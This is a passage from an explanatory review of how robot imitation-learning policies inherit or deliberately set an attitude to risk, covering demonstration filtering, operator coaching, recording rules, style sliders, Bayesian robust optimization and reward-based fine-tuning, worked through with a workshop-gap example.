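Russo's theorem and the gambling example are compatible, because the theorem concerns only how often an attempt succeeds. If success means finishing within 15 seconds, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 62 to 95 per cent, as the theorem guarantees, but also raises the collision rate from 3.25 to 5 per cent. A trip that misses the limit by 5 seconds counts the same as one that misses it by 95. Russo warns that setting a threshold on the return can produce larger improvements but risks pursuing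 the wrong objective.

Imitating even a single lucky recording can be dangerous. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a demonstrator twice takes a risky action that could trap it permanently, then plays safe. The demonstrator never gets trapped, but a copy that tries to visit the same places equally often has to take the same risk and may not be as lucky.

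They also tested a larger version on a grid of 100 squares, some of which could trap the robot. The demonstration crossed all of them without getting stuck. A number set how strongly the robot's planning weighted bad outcomes, and the researchers measured how far each run departed from the demonstration:

| Weight on bad outcomes | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch in 128 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (nearly risk-neutral) | 0.106 | 0.81 |
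| 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

The most cautious robot almost entirely avoided the dangerous squares for the first 40 steps and visited them later, when getting stuck would affect its score less. Its worst mismatch with the demonstration was roughly half as large, but its average mismatch was nearly twice as large. These figures don't measure damage, and the demonstrator was artificial. Still, they show that imitating a lucky run closely on average can mean accepting some very poor runs.

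### Repairing recordings instead of discarding them

NEEDLEWORK, which adds shortcuts to recordings, avoids some of the losses from filtering. Ren and colleagues also keep the original actions, so the policy still has examples of what to do in the places a shortcut skips. On a real robot, the method raised success by 24 points for folding sweaters and 18 points for racking dishes over the best other method for each task. In simulation, policies trained this way also recovered more often when they started in the middle of a failure.

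A shortcut between two successful recordings must save time. If the current recording has $T_i-t$ steps left, and a bridge of $\ell$ steps leads to a point in another recording with $T_j-t'$ steps left, the saving is

$$(T_i-t)-\big[\ell+(T_j-t')\big]$$

and the method keeps only bridges for which this is positive. At the workshop fork, a detour has 20 seconds left and a successful gap trip has 10. A bridge that takes 1 second therefore saves 9. The method checks only the bridge itself, not how often the rest of the gap trip would end in a collision.

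If each of the 70 detours gained one such bridge, and the bridges counted as much as the original choices, the share of choices at the fork that take the gap would rise from 64 to 73 per cent. This effect is milder than that of keeping only the fastest half, because C's detours would still be in the data, but the method would add bold choices to a cautious operator's recordings. Failed gap trips would supply places to recover from, but they would not count against entering the gap.

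### Coaching operators between attempts

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent poor recordings. After each attempt, the system scores jerky motion, stalling, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and commands close to the robot's limits. A model that interprets images estimates how far the task has progressed. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change.

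The researchers checked the system on 100 recordings, 28 of which an expert had judged to be failures. It identified 24 of the 28 and wrongly flagged two successes. Feedback on a 50-second attempt took another 43 seconds, or about 20 if the analysis began during the attempt, while an expert reviewer needed 15 seconds.

Three novices then tried the system with a humanoid robot. In a task that involved passing an object from one hand to the other and dropping it in a bin, the novice who received feedback succeeded in 87 per cent of 30 attempts. The two without feedback succeeded in 67 and 53 per cent. Only one person received feedback on this task, so the difference could easily reflect the people rather than the coaching. Narayanan and colleagues did not train a policy on the recordings, so it is also unknown whether coaching demonstrators would have produced a better policy.

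Coaching could change operators' attitudes to risk as well as their skill. The system sets its thresholds from experts' recordings, so an operator who pauses longer than the experts did before a dangerous movement may be told to stop stalling. An engineer can undo a filter by returning to the original files, but after coaching there may be no recording of how the operator would have acted without it.

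### Failures too rare for the tests

The experiments with DemInf, Demo-SCORE, CUPID and NEEDLEWORK measure success rates and, in some cases, completion times. None tests whether filtering changes how often a rare but serious failure occurs. The recycling-bin experiment comes closest, but its unfiltered policy failed every time, which made the weakness easy to find.

A test for rare failures would need many more runs than the 10 to 50 used in the real-robot tests of these four methods. An engineer would need about 2,000 runs of each policy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise in workshop collisions from 3.25 to 5 per cent. Until such tests exist, engineers can at least keep the failed recordings in a separate file, because anyone estimating how dangerous the gap is will need to count them, even if the policy doesn't imitate them.

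## Setting a policy's risk level instead of inheriting it

Filtering changes a policy's attitude to risk as a side effect, but designers can also set it deliberately. They can give operators rules, train a policy with an adjustable style, make it plan for the chance that its inferred goal is wrong, or train it further by trial and error with a reward once it has learned to imitate.

### Writing caution into the recording rules

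If the workshop owner orders every operator to take the detour, the recordings give the policy no example of entering the gap. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind for a dataset of 10,563 recordings, covering 60 tasks in which a person works beside a two-armed robot. The operator had to pull the arms back whenever the robot was about to hit the person or something the person was holding.

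The rule came from an early failure. Operators sorting waste next to a colleague had stopped the robot arms when the colleague came near, and the policy trained on their recordings often collided with people. When operators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to do the same. Stopping may have left too little margin, since a policy that reacts slightly late is already in the person's way.

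Song and colleagues then trained two large pretrained models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 recordings per task. For comparison, they trained both on recordings of the same tasks with nobody else present. The models collided far less often after training on the recordings with people. In two tasks with a shared work area, π0.5 drew back in all 92 encounters with a person's arm, and GR00T did so in about 93 per cent of 110.

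Having no collisions in 92 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 per cent. These tasks averaged two or three encounters per attempt, so the test can't rule out a collision in about one attempt in twelve. When two people worked beside π0.5 at once, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the recordings.

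The comparison recordings lacked both the person and the rule, so the main experiment can't separate their effects. The early version is better evidence for the rule's effect because a person was present then too, but Song and colleagues report no collision figures for it.

Operators' own attitudes to risk can still affect the recordings, because the rule leaves each operator to judge when a collision is near. One may pull back at 30 centimetres and another at 5. Making the policy more or less cautious later would also take new recordings, as it did when Tesla gave its system extra training on full stops.

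### A slider from conservative to aggressive

The StyleDrive researchers gave a driving network three style labels. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with a number from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), which the person in the car sets with a slider.

Their training data came from people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told them to vary their style on purpose, for example by sometimes turning left in front of oncoming traffic and sometimes waiting. A scoring rule then compared pairs of recorded moments. Speed and heavy use of the accelerator raised the score. Within 20 metres of another vehicle, so did driving close to it and moving away from the lane line. From these comparisons, a network learned a style value $V$ for each moment, such that

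$$P(\text{moment 1 is more aggressive than moment 2})=\frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}$$

The policy learned to reproduce the recorded driving with this value as an input. A second set of numbers captured differences unrelated to aggressiveness, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout. When the policy drives, these numbers are set to zero and only the slider changes.

In the published examples, higher style values produce faster planned paths at a left turn. On a straight road, the car waits behind other vehicles when the value is low and overtakes them when it is high. Liu and colleagues took the sequence of style values from a human drive, fed it to the policy and measured the style of the resulting drive. The measured values matched the input values more closely than they did for a network with three labels. However, each network measured the style of its own driving, so the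 test would not reveal an error that affected both the measuring and the driving.

The safety results are less informative. On 20 random simulated routes, STAGE safely completed 92.1 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 78.6 per cent for the three-label network and 51.0 per cent for behaviour cloning. The results varied so much between routes that STAGE's lead over the three-label network could be chance. Liu and colleagues don't break STAGE's figure down by style value, so we can't tell whether the aggressive settings crash more often.

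The same slider value can also produce different behavior in different situations. Liu and colleagues report that one value may produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver may have to keep adjusting the slider.

More seriously, the scoring rule measures how aggressive a movement looks rather than how often it ends badly. In the workshop, a fast trip through the gap would get the same score whether 1 or 20 per cent of such trips ended in a collision.

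### Planning for a misunderstood goal

A robot that infers people's goals from recordings may get them wrong. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer decide how strongly to guard against this. Their method, BROIL, starts with many reward functions that could explain the recordings, each with a probability. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

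$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's average return if $R$ is the true reward. The first term averages this over all the candidate rewards, and the second over only the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of them. Unlike in the earlier formulas, $\alpha$ is the fraction left out here, so an $\alpha$ of 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. At 1, the robot does what is best on average across the candidates. At 0, it considers only the candidates under which it would do worst.

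Suppose the workshop engineer knows that 5 per cent of gap trips end in a collision but not how much a collision matters. With 90 per cent probability it is as bad as a 100-second delay, and with 10 per cent probability, because the part may be fragile, as bad as a 500-second one. The gap then costs an average of 15 seconds under the first reward and 35 under the second, while the detour always costs 20. Averaged over both rewards, the gap costs 17 seconds. In the worst tenth of the candidates it costs 35. The robot takes the detour if

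$$17\lambda+35(1-\lambda)>20$$

which holds for any $\lambda$ below about 0.83.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a simulated factory that can replace ageing machine parts or leave them. Replacement is expensive, while leaving old parts is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. The policy never replaced anything with $\lambda=1$, but with $\lambda=0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the return for the worst 1 per cent of candidates.

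BROIL averages over collisions before it applies CVaR, so this caution is about the goal, not about accidents. If the engineer were certain that a collision should count as 100 seconds, the gap would count as 15 seconds under every candidate, and the robot would take it even at $\lambda=0$. Methods that match an expert's CVaR account for the risk of accidents but inherit the expert's attitude to it. Brown and colleagues deliberately don't match the demonstrator, so their policy may be safer than the demonstrations.

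What counts as cautious also depends on whether a policy's return is measured relative to the demonstrator's. In a grid world, a demonstrator avoided red squares, but one recording could not show how bad they were. The $\lambda=0$ policy avoided red completely when Brown and colleagues measured its return relative to the demonstrator's. When they used the return alone, the $\lambda=0$ policy took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too.

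Finding the candidate rewards used to be slow because the computer had to solve the planning problem again for each one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by using rankings of the demonstrations. For video games, they generated 100,000 candidates in five minutes on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous movements and to environments without a known model. But if none of the candidates assigns a large penalty to collisions, no value of $\lambda$ will make the robot avoid them.

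### Results a demonstrator would accept

People often settle for a result that is good enough. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) therefore train a policy to produce results its demonstrators would accept, without trying to learn each person's minimum standard.

They list several costs, such as a lunar lander's distance from its pad, its speed and its tilt. If an attempt is no worse than a demonstration on any of these, the demonstrator should accept it, however they weigh one cost against another. Training minimises how far the policy's attempt $\xi$ is from beating the demonstration $\tilde\xi$ by a margin on every cost:

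$$\sum_k \max\Big(a_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+1,\;0\Big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th cost and $1/a_k$ is the margin. Once the policy beats a demonstration by the full margin, that demonstration no longer affects training, so poor demonstrations soon lose their influence.

Shah and colleagues scored each policy by how often its attempts matched or beat a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often another demonstration did. The version of their method that practises in simulation scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on five simulated tasks. Behaviour cloning and GAIL each scored higher on at least one task but scored zero on others.

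Trained on recordings of people flying the lunar lander, this version scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the people and −75 for behaviour cloning. Other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, so the result depends on the details of training.

Suppose we judge each workshop trip by its time and number of collisions. A gap trip without a collision is at least as good as every recorded trip, including C's detours, so a policy that always takes the gap would be acceptable about 95 per cent of the time. A policy that always takes the detour would be acceptable only 38 per cent of the time, because it is slower than A's successful trips. The gap policy would still be acceptable more often than the detour policy if a fifth of gap trips ended in a collision.

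C may accept each successful gap trip and still object to the policy because of the unsuccessful ones. The training formula penalises a large shortfall more than a small one, but the rate of acceptable results doesn't measure how bad the unacceptable ones are.

### Slow movement as a sign of danger

People slow down in tight spaces, so their speed can indicate where a mistake would be dangerous. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use this to decide when a robot in training should hand control back to a person. They estimate the risk in situation $s$ as

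$$\text{Risk}(s)=\frac{\sigma_\pi^2(s)}{\mu_v(s)+\sigma_v(s)}$$

The robot's risk in a given situation is a ratio. The numerator measures how much several separately trained copies of the policy disagree about what to do. The denominator is the demonstrator's average speed in that situation plus the standard deviation of that speed. The robot asks for help when the risk exceeds a threshold, so a designer can make it more cautious by lowering the threshold.

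Four people with robotics experience used the method to teach a robot arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. No attempt failed during training, whereas about 60 per cent failed with a method that considered only the disagreement between policies. After training, the robot succeeded in every test run without help, compared with 42.5 and 55 per cent of runs for the other method on the two tasks. The tests were small, with ten runs per person on each task.

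Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that the method may not work with demonstrators who sacrifice safety for speed. Suppose demonstrator A drives through the workshop gap at 1 metre per second, give or take 0.2, and demonstrator B at 0.3, give or take 0.1. For the same disagreement between policies, a robot trained by A would estimate a third of the risk that a robot trained by B would, so A's boldness would make the gap look safe. A delayed video feed could instead make an open space look dangerous.

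### Practice with a reward after imitation

Robotics companies now also let robots practise after imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The training works in four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
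2. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, the total reward still to come.
3. For each recorded action, a calculation compares what followed with what the network had predicted. Actions that did sufficiently well get the label "positive" and the others "negative".
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. In use, the robot asks it for positive actions.

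On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The reward for each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it ends in failure}\\ -1 & \text{for every other step}\end{cases}$$

The reward therefore includes rare failures that occur during practice, but it penalizes them all equally. An espresso attempt incurs the same penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, whether the robot spills the coffee or takes longer than 200 seconds. Amin and colleagues choose a large constant to give failed attempts low values, not to represent the harm a failure does. In the workshop, if each step takes one second and a collision ends the trip, going through the gap incurs an average penalty of $10+0.05\,C_{\text{fail}}$. The detour is better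 once $C_{\text{fail}}$ exceeds 200, so the constant determines how cautious the robot is, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

The labels in step 3 can weaken this effect. Amin and colleagues define the advantage of an action as

$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted reward from observation $o_t$ onwards and $N$ is how many steps the calculation looks ahead. Let $C_{\text{fail}}$ be 1,000 and let an action count as positive if its advantage is above zero. The average total is then −60 for the gap, −20 for the detour and −46 for the recorded mixture.

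If the calculation covers only the next step or two, it uses the prediction for a robot that has just entered the gap, which includes the chance of a collision. The gap gets an advantage of about −14 and the detour +26, so the robot takes the detour. If the calculation covers the whole trip, a lucky gap trip gets +36 and only collisions get a negative advantage, so the robot still takes the gap 64 per cent of the time. The full-trip calculation selects for luck in the same way that filters do.

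The second network predicts a distribution of totals, divided into 201 ranges, but Amin and colleagues use only its average. Designers could in principle calculate a CVaR from the same distribution and use it to set the robot's caution directly. They would still need examples of the failure, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of never occurring in 300.

The corrections, which always get the label "positive", can also reintroduce the demonstrators' attitudes. An expert who takes over at the slightest doubt teaches the robot more caution than one who waits.

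Other rewards contain even less information about failure. *Drifting Field Policy* (Koo and colleagues) rewarded only success. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used practice to make a driving model more aggressive. Its reward measures how close a planned path is to that of a human driver with the desired style, and has no separate term for collisions. The practice is therefore another form of imitation, although a later filter discards unsuitable plans.

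### Whose attitude to risk

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Physical Intelligence model as "steerable". Someone still has to choose the setting for any adjustable robot, and that person may not be the one who gets hurt. With STAGE, the person in the car moves the slider, but a cyclist in the next lane shares the risk. Brown, Niekum and Petrik let the user choose $\lambda$ and suggest that a car needs more caution than a vacuum cleaner. Shah and colleagues try to satisfy the demonstrators, who may never be near the finished robot. The operators in HABIT had to put the safety of the person beside the robot first, a rule that addresses that person's interests but not those of the owner waiting for the work.

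Averaging everyone's attitudes doesn't resolve the disagreement. If the workshop owner wants the robot to use the gap every time and a colleague who works beside it wants it never to do so, a robot that uses the gap half the time still exposes the colleague to half the collisions that constant use would cause.

Suppose one collision in 100 injures the colleague. Then every 2,000 trips through the gap cause one injury on average and save the owner 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. CVaR can give the injury more weight, and $\lambda$ can allow for doubt about how bad it is, but someone must first say how many seconds an injury is worth. The owner and the colleague would probably give different answers. A safety regulator could forbid the gap whenever someone is standing beside it and let the owner choose the route the rest of the time.
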